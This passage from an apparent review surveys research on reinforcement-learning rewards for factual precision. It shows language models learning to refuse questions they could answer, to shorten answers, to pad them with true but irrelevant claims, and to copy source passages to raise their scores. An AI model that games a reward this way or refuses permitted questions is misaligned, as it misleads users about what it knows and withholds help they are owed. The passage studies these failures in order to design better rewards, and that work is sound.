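The collapse requires three conditions, and in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
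- The questions must share a few parameters that turn the model's confidence into a decision, and confidence must be able to move that decision only within a limited range.
- Abstaining must be an action that the model chooses during training.

If each question had its own score, the hard questions would not affect the easy ones, and with a weak KL penalty the model would learn the right rule.

The first condition also shows that this theory can't explain the Search-R1 collapse. Plain F1 doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model never loses points by answering every question.

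### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answering short trivia questions. They restricted the first word of each output to two options, one that began an answer and one that refused. The training set mixed questions the model found easy with questions it found hard, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points.

The researchers then tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, and it kept falling. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. All three runs gave the same result.

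When a control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 1.000. This showed that the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps, then answered almost nothing for about 6,000. It started answering again between steps 6,300 and 7,900, which is longer than most developers would wait. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that it can take extremely long, and the smaller model showed no sign of recovering by step 8,000.

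GRPO can also cancel out the effect of a larger penalty, because its usual form divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has 15 refusals and one wrong answer. With λ at 1, the wrong answer's reward is −1 and its advantage is −√15, or about −3.9. With λ at 9, its reward is −9, but the standard deviation is also nine times as large, so the advantage is still −3.9. A single right answer among 15 refusals would get +3.9.

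Once answers are this rare, right and wrong ones carry equal weight whatever penalty the designer chose, so the threshold for answering moves to 50 percent. With λ at 3, GRPO would then push the model to answer questions it has a 60 percent chance of getting right, although the designer wanted 75 percent. The experiments with full language models used a method without this division, so the division didn't cause the collapse there.

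Che and colleagues discuss two examples, TruthRL and TIAR, in which training with such rewards reduced false answers without making the models refuse everything. Both set λ to 1, where the change of threshold makes no difference, and their training questions may also have been easy enough that answering all of them gained points. However, Che and colleagues calculate from a 2025 benchmark that at least 33 public frontier models would have lost points on average even with λ at 1. Those questions were difficult, and newer models may do better, but the first condition isn't unusual.

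### Reporting confidence and deciding later

As a fix, Che and colleagues propose requiring the model to answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the system shows an answer only if c is above λ/(1 + λ). In effect, this is a minimum-output rule that applies only during training. A developer can also change λ later without retraining, for example to raise the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9.

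The reward for each answer is:

a × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a is the weight on being right. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. Its pull on c doesn't fade as c approaches 0, so a model that reports too little confidence gets a strong signal to report more.

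The squared term on its own would have a degenerate solution, which is to answer wrongly on purpose and report a confidence of 0. This scores 1, the maximum, while a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 0.3 averages only 0.79. Che and colleagues prove that giving correctness any weight a above 1 removes this incentive, and they use 2. The honest model then averages 1.39, while the deliberately wrong one still scores 1.

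In a simulation with λ at 4.5, the best possible policy answers 46.9 percent of the questions. The policy trained to choose between answering and abstaining answered none, while the one trained to report confidence answered 44.2 percent and earned 97 percent of the best possible reward.

The results with language models support the same conclusion. On the same mixture of questions, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent, and the share of answers above the confidence threshold rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent. The larger model finished with 94 percent accuracy and 98 percent of answers above the threshold.

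The language models in these tests all came from one family and answered short factual questions, and the training mixtures were built to meet the conditions for collapse. The models refused with a single designated word, and nobody has tested whether the results hold when a model can refuse in its own words. The researchers also read the model's confidence from its internal state with a small added component, so the experiments don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in text.

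### Step rewards and missing final answers

Models can also stop giving final answers when a reward scores their intermediate steps. Whether this is a precision effect depends on how the step scores are combined. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method by Zou and colleagues that averages the step scores and mixes the result with a reward for a correct final answer. An average behaves like precision because adding a step with a below-average score lowers it.

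Suppose the average step score and the outcome reward have equal weight, and a model has written two steps that score 0.9 each. Stopping there earns 0.45. Adding a final step that gives the answer and scores 0.5 earns an expected 0.383 plus half the probability of being right, so finishing is better only if that probability is above about 13 percent. The outcome reward makes answering the better choice on most questions, but on very hard ones the model earns more by leaving out the answer.

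*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar-looking failure in a model trained to edit videos with software tools. The model was rewarded for the finished result and for the quality of its steps. With a fixed weight on the step reward, 44.1 percent of attempts ended before the model delivered a result, compared with 0.3 percent when only the result was rewarded. Late in training, the step reward kept rising while the result reward fell.

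But this model was producing too much. It kept calling tools to gather evidence and used up its budget before it gave a result, much like the chemistry model trained on recall. The paper attributes the failure to overuse of behaviours that the step reward encouraged, such as inspecting the video and reflecting. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, each extra step can raise it. If the reward is their average, adding steps doesn't in itself raise it, and the model would gain only by avoiding a low-scoring final step. The described behaviour fits a summed reward better, so it isn't good evidence of a precision effect.

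The remedy there was to reduce the weight on the step reward during training until only the outcome counted. On three of the four task types, this gave an average score of 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone. On the fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcomes alone.

*PRPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on step scores without any outcome reward, and the model's responses became shorter until they were meaningless strings. Training compared the score at each point with the average and discouraged whatever fell below it, much as a precision reward discourages a below-average item. The paper, however, attributes the result to fluctuating scores that send conflicting signals within a response.

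*PRPO* also discusses an existing fix that uses only the lowest step score in a response. This may stop the conflicting signals, but it doesn't reward longer reasoning. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a response with one safe step is hard to outscore unless the reward also depends on the final answer being correct.

A more careful study found no such shrinking. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each part of a solution credit for how much it raised the chance of reaching the right answer, and added this credit to the usual outcome advantage. When they varied the weight of this credit, they centred it within each solution, so some parts gained only as others lost. This isn't a precision reward, because leaving out a weak part doesn't raise a solution's average credit. With a small weight, accuracy was about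 the same as without the added credit. With a large weight, accuracy ended 12.4 percentage points lower, but response length hardly changed.

Some models trained by Singh and colleagues gradually stopped putting the final answer in the required box, with or without step credit. The cause was a lenient scorer, which accepted the last number in the text if a solution had no boxed answer. When the researchers retrained the affected setups with a scorer that rewarded only boxed answers, they found no drift away from the box in 2,196 evaluations and no loss of accuracy.

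## Do language models rewarded for factual precision learn to say less?

Some language models rewarded for factual precision learn to say less. When answering a factual question at length, a model can leave out every fact it is unsure of without abstaining entirely, and the reward scores such an answer above a fuller one with a few mistakes. Other models score well by making true statements that don't answer the question or by copying sentences from their sources.

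### Checking an answer claim by claim

Factual precision is usually measured with FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) or VeriScore (2024). A language model splits the answer into *atomic claims*, statements that each carry one piece of information. The tool then retrieves evidence for each claim from Wikipedia or a web search, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Precision is the fraction of claims that are supported. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim, so its precision is 0.5.

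An unsupported claim isn't always false, because the scorer may have failed to find the evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims with labels that two of the researchers assigned by hand. Where the two labelers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. The choice of source matters even more. When the researchers checked an untrained Llama model's biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140.

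SAFE checks whether each claim is relevant to the question, while VeriScore credits any supported claim, relevant or not. The VeriScore paper argues that SAFE's relevance check throws out many claims worth checking.

### A target in place of recall

Recall requires a complete list of the correct items, and nobody can list everything that might belong in a biography. The *F1@K* score therefore replaces the list with a target of K supported claims. If an answer has T claims and S of them are supported:

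- Precision = S/T
- Recall at K = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K), or 0 if S is 0

The table shows three possible answers with K at 20.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Short answer | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Long answer | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 |

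The single claim scores highest on precision and lowest on F1@20. Until an answer has K supported claims, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. As with ordinary F1, a new claim then helps if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise any further, so the score behaves like precision alone, and another claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim so far.

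There is no correct value of K. Researchers often use the median number of claims in the answers of the models they are comparing, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the study. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with values of K from 5 to 29, and the untrained model's F1@K ranged from 0.442 down to 0.331. In another check, adding a single training run to the comparison raised K from 20 to 23, and one method's only significant gain disappeared.

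### More facts, but not about the question

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper first released in August 2025, avoid K altogether and report the number of supported claims. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 questions, with this reward for a correctly formatted answer:

S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant. A badly formatted answer gets −1.

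To see what each term did, they trained versions that weighted the terms differently. The table gives averages over six tests, with precision and preference in percent.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
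| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The precision term alone raised precision by 24.7 points. The model made fewer claims, about 40 instead of 46, but more of them were supported than before. Yet the judge preferred its answers only 43.5 percent of the time, because some of the facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

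The 1 in the denominator helps explain this. One true claim scores 1/2, while thirty true claims score 30/31, so the term isn't pure precision. A new claim raises the term's expected value whenever the claim's chance of being supported is above the term's current value. For the six candidates in the retrieval example, the best output under this formula has three items instead of one.

It also means that a model can raise its reward by padding its answer with safe claims. With the original model's average counts, the term is 23.5/46.6, or about 0.50. Removing ten unsupported claims would raise it to 0.64, and adding ten supported ones would raise it to 0.59. A model that knows little about Leon Wildes can still add claims about immigration law that are almost certain to be right.

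The detail term made the problem worse. With λ at 0.01 and no relevance term, precision and the number of supported claims both rose again, but the preference rate fell to 36.9 percent. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both precision and the claim count.

The relevance term raised the preference rate to 54.4 percent with almost no loss of precision, but it wasn't enough to offset a strong detail term. With λ at 0.1, the model gave 88 percent more supported claims than the original (44.2, up from 23.5), and its precision was 22 points higher, but the judge preferred its answers only 45.7 percent of the time. At that weight, the increase in supported claims adds about 0.06 to the reward, compared with 0.1 for winning the judge's comparison. The main model uses only precision and relevance.

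The paper's introduction says that a model trained only for factuality writes much shorter and less detailed answers. The table doesn't show this, but an earlier stage of the training does. Before reinforcement learning, the original model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, and Chen and colleagues trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each. This raised precision from 45.0 to 55.9 percent but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised supported claims above their original level.

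All of these results come from automatic scorers. Chen and colleagues used a different judge for the final comparison than for training, but they did no human evaluation.

### Answers that shrank

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues saw the outcome that Chen and colleagues describe in their introduction. They trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B with a stricter reward, which gave an answer 1 if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to another 0.2 if the answer contained little information.

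An all-or-nothing reward discourages length more strongly than precision does. Suppose each claim has a 95 percent chance of being supported, independently of the others. Expected precision is then 0.95 at any length, but the chance that every claim is supported falls from 0.95 for one claim to 0.77 for five and 0.36 for twenty. Even if the one-claim answer loses the full 0.2 for lack of information, its expected reward is 0.75, about twice that of the twenty-claim answer.

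The table shows how the models changed on two tests when the reward covered only the final answer. The number of supported claims is the total number of claims multiplied by the share that were supported.

| Model and test | Claims, before and after | Share supported, before and after | Supported claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9% → 96.2% | 20.3 → 10.8 |
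| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 90.5% | 19.7 → 14.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.7 → 9.6 | 19.1% → 32.7% | 3.8 → 3.1 |

The trained models' answers contained fewer mistakes but also fewer facts. Qwen3-4B lost almost half of its correct claims on LongFact, where about nine in ten of its claims had been correct before training. But when the reward instead applied to the model's summary of its own reasoning, Qwen3-4B's supported claims on FActScore rose from 4.8 to 6.1.

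Some of the claims were lost because the trained Qwen3-4B refused to answer about 30 percent of the FActScore questions. It probably did so because its training also included short questions on which a refusal earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. The study's response-level accuracy also counts a long answer with no claims as fully correct.

Wang and colleagues call the brief answers evasive and tried two more ways to prevent them. The first rewarded the model when a judge, told to ignore accuracy, found its answer more informative than the original model's. This didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge still chose the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The second reward was the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, up to a maximum of 1, so the model could raise it by adding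 false claims. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in their reward formulas, starting models and training, so comparing them directly can't identify the cause. A follow-up by the group behind the 2025 study comes closer because it holds most of these factors fixed. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two starting models with the same set of rewards. One reward was the earlier all-or-nothing test, and another added Chen and colleagues' detail and relevance terms to it, each with a weight of 0.1.

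They also built a recall term. For each question, two language models listed the points a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists into a checklist. The table gives the average number of claims, the percentage of answers with no unsupported claims, and the checklist coverage score out of 100.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: claims | Fully supported | Coverage | DeepSeek 8B: claims | Fully supported | Coverage |
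|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.0 | 21.4 | 45.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 | 36.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 11.7 | 41.2 | 33.4 | 8.6 | 51.2 | 16.3 |
| All-or-nothing, detail, relevance | 19.9 | 30.8 | 41.8 | 8.9 | 49.6 | 22.3 |
| All-or-nothing, checklist, relevance | 24.9 | 27.3 | 49.9 | 17.8 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Checklist alone | 36.0 | 9.7 | 54.6 | 34.5 | 14.9 | 52.8 |

The all-or-nothing reward shortened both models' answers. With the detail and relevance terms added, Qwen3-4B gave longer answers than before training, but the DeepSeek model still made less than half as many claims as it had before training. The same reward can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending on the starting model.

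The detail term was probably too weak for the DeepSeek model. Going from 19 supported claims to 9 lowers that term by about 0.07, while the model's share of fully supported answers rose by 0.29. In early runs, the model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. This penalty could exclude the most extreme answers, but the final model still made fewer than nine claims on average.

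The checklist worked better because it identifies what is missing. Combined with the other two terms, it raised coverage and the share of fully supported answers above their original levels for both models. Used alone, it led to a very large number of claims, as other recall-only rewards have, and fewer than one in ten of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, give more evidence that the starting model matters. They reran training from four starting models, with a VeriScore reward based on Chen and colleagues' work. Average F1@K rose most for Llama-3.1-8B, the model Chen and colleagues had used, from 61.5 to 68.0 percent. It rose from 67.5 to 69.2 percent for Qwen3-14B and fell slightly for the two smaller Qwen3 models. F1@K combines precision with the number of supported claims, so these averages don't show which models' answers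 became longer.

The reward formula is another plausible explanation. S/(T + 1) rewards a model for adding claims that are almost certain to be right, while an all-or-nothing reward doesn't. In their first study, Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the plain share of supported claims and found only a small gain in claim-level accuracy over the all-or-nothing version. They don't report how this affected the number of claims, which is the comparison needed to settle the question.

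The evidence that training length matters is weak. Chen and colleagues made one pass over their questions, or about 3,700 steps. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training for 400 steps, adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and their model made fewer supported claims than the original. On biographies, the count fell from 12.0 to 10.1, but it had already fallen to 10.3 after the supervised stage, so reinforcement learning accounted for little of the drop. Chen and colleagues also saw answer length rise sharply early in training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models first shorten their answers and later lengthen them.

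Luo and colleagues train a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then write an answer based on the reliable steps, instead of rewarding precision directly. GPT-5 produced the training answers by revising the model's own answers without adding new information. This method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K to 71.8 percent, compared with 68.0 percent from reinforcement learning. Training the same model to abstain when it was likely to be wrong lowered the score to 24.2 percent, because recall is zero on refused questions.

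### True claims about something else

In an October 2026 study, Amatya and colleagues tested five methods for making models more factual, including Chen and colleagues', and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and ran the same tests, no method substantially improved on the original model.

*Filler claims* are claims that are supported but irrelevant. For every method that answers at length, about two fifths of long answers contained at least one. One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, said that it might have no information about him, explained what garden designers do, and named a few famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. An average biography from the same method has about 10 supported claims out of 25, which scores about 0.38, and winning the judge's comparison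 could add only 0.1. Changing the subject therefore earns about twice the reward of a typical attempt at the question.

These results show that filler raises the reward, but not that training taught the model to produce it. The short training run barely changed the model, and filler also appeared under methods with quite different rewards. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies by 6.8 points and the trained model's by only 4.1. The filter that identified irrelevant claims was also often wrong. When the two human labellers agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55 percent of its removals. Chen and colleagues' falling preference rates are better evidence that models learn to produce filler.

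A precision measure could withhold credit for filler. The FORK reward from Ryu and colleagues does this by requiring each sentence to be necessary as well as correct.

FAITH, another of the five methods, shortened answers the most, cutting the average biography from 274 words to 3. These answers averaged 0.4 supported claims but had the highest precision of any method on biographies, at 0.374. Their F1@K was about 0.04.

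FAITH's reward accepts an answer that is only part of the correct one, so a fragment can earn full credit. But Amatya and colleagues attribute the three-word biographies mainly to the supervised training data, which consists of very short answers, because the biographies were already that short before reinforcement learning began.

FAITH's average precision depended heavily on the zero-division convention. On a set of general questions, most of its answers contained no claims. Scoring those answers as 0 gives an average precision of 0.101, and leaving them out gives 0.781, higher than any other method in the comparison.

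A method called KnowRL shows the same problem with refusals. Its published accuracy counts only the questions that the model attempts. On a set of 500 short questions, this accuracy rose from 2.00 percent before training to 5.71 percent for the released model. But the number of correct answers fell from nine to two, because the released model declined to answer 93 percent of the questions.

FactAlign, which uses F1@100 to choose which answers count as good examples, didn't shorten its answers this way. Its released model made about as many claims as the original (45.2 compared with 46.0), and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. This fits the idea that a target protects against silence, although Amatya and colleagues couldn't reproduce the improvement when they retrained a smaller model without part of the original data.

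### Copying from the source

A model given source texts can raise its precision by copying them. Summarisation researchers saw this earlier. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2023 in which summaries became more faithful to the source largely by reusing its wording. It also cites Roit and colleagues (2023), who rewarded summaries for containing only what the source text implies. That reward could make summaries more consistent with the source but less informative.

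Pham and colleagues studied the same incentive in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. Their basic reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model finds supported by the passages. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as authored otherwise.

If s_c is the share of copied sentences that are supported, s_a the same share for authored sentences, and ρ the proportion of sentences that are copied, then:

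Reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

On the ASQA question set, the checker rejected 15.3 percent of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B authored and 4.2 percent of those it copied. The reward is therefore about 0.85 for an answer with no copying and 0.96 for one that is entirely copied, so copying raises the reward without making the model's own sentences more reliable. People who labelled a separate collection of answers also found errors in 12.2 percent of authored sentences and 1.9 percent of copied ones, so the checker alone doesn't explain the gap.

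The researchers trained the model on this reward and then tried several defences, including a KL penalty and a penalty for copying. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and a version of it in which both answers in a pair copied about equally. The table gives results on ASQA, in percent except for length. A *vacuous* sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's text.

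| Training | Reward | Length in words | Words copied | Refusals | Vacuous sentences | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 41.8 |
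| DPO, equal copying in each pair | 90.4 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 43.8 |

Without a defence, the model's answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and most of what remained was copied. The reward came close to its maximum while the answers became much less useful.

The defences mostly replaced one problem with another. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. The copy penalty reduced copying by more than two thirds, but the model then declined to answer almost two out of three questions. DPO increased copying less than GRPO did. Matching the pairs reduced copying further, but not to its original level.

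The shortcut also depends on the model. Across five question sets, GRPO with a KL penalty raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusals from 5 to 44 percent. The two Llama models refused slightly less often than before but copied more.

Pham and colleagues trace part of the problem to GRPO, which pushes every sentence in an answer up or down with the whole answer. Among the sentences that GRPO moved in their samples, it pushed up copied ones at nearly the same rate (72.0 percent) as authored ones that were supported and not vacuous (75.5 percent).

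Their remedy, called Authored-Sentence Credit, changes both the reward and the comparison. A sentence earns credit only if it is authored, not vacuous, and supported by the passages. Training then compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences in the eight answers sampled for that question. A copied sentence gets no credit, so it isn't rewarded for being part of a good answer.

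This worked on all four models and all five question sets. The error rate of authored sentences fell by a median of 38 percent, and the number of supported authored sentences rose by a median of 46 percent. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals all fell below their original levels. Both main tests in the reward seem necessary. Without the test for copying, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. Its error rate on one question set doubled when the reward lacked the test for vacuous sentences.

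Human checkers found 24.8 percent of sentences unsupported in answers from one of the trained Llama models, down from 33.2 percent before training. Two judge models compared whole answers and rated the trained models about equal to the originals, so reliability improved with no clear loss of overall quality, but little overall improvement either.

The reward doesn't count sentences, so it doesn't guarantee that answers stay long. The copy test compares exact words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored, although the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The clearest drawback is that the trained models refuse too rarely. When the passages don't contain the answer, they still try to give one, and the judge preferred the original model's refusal.
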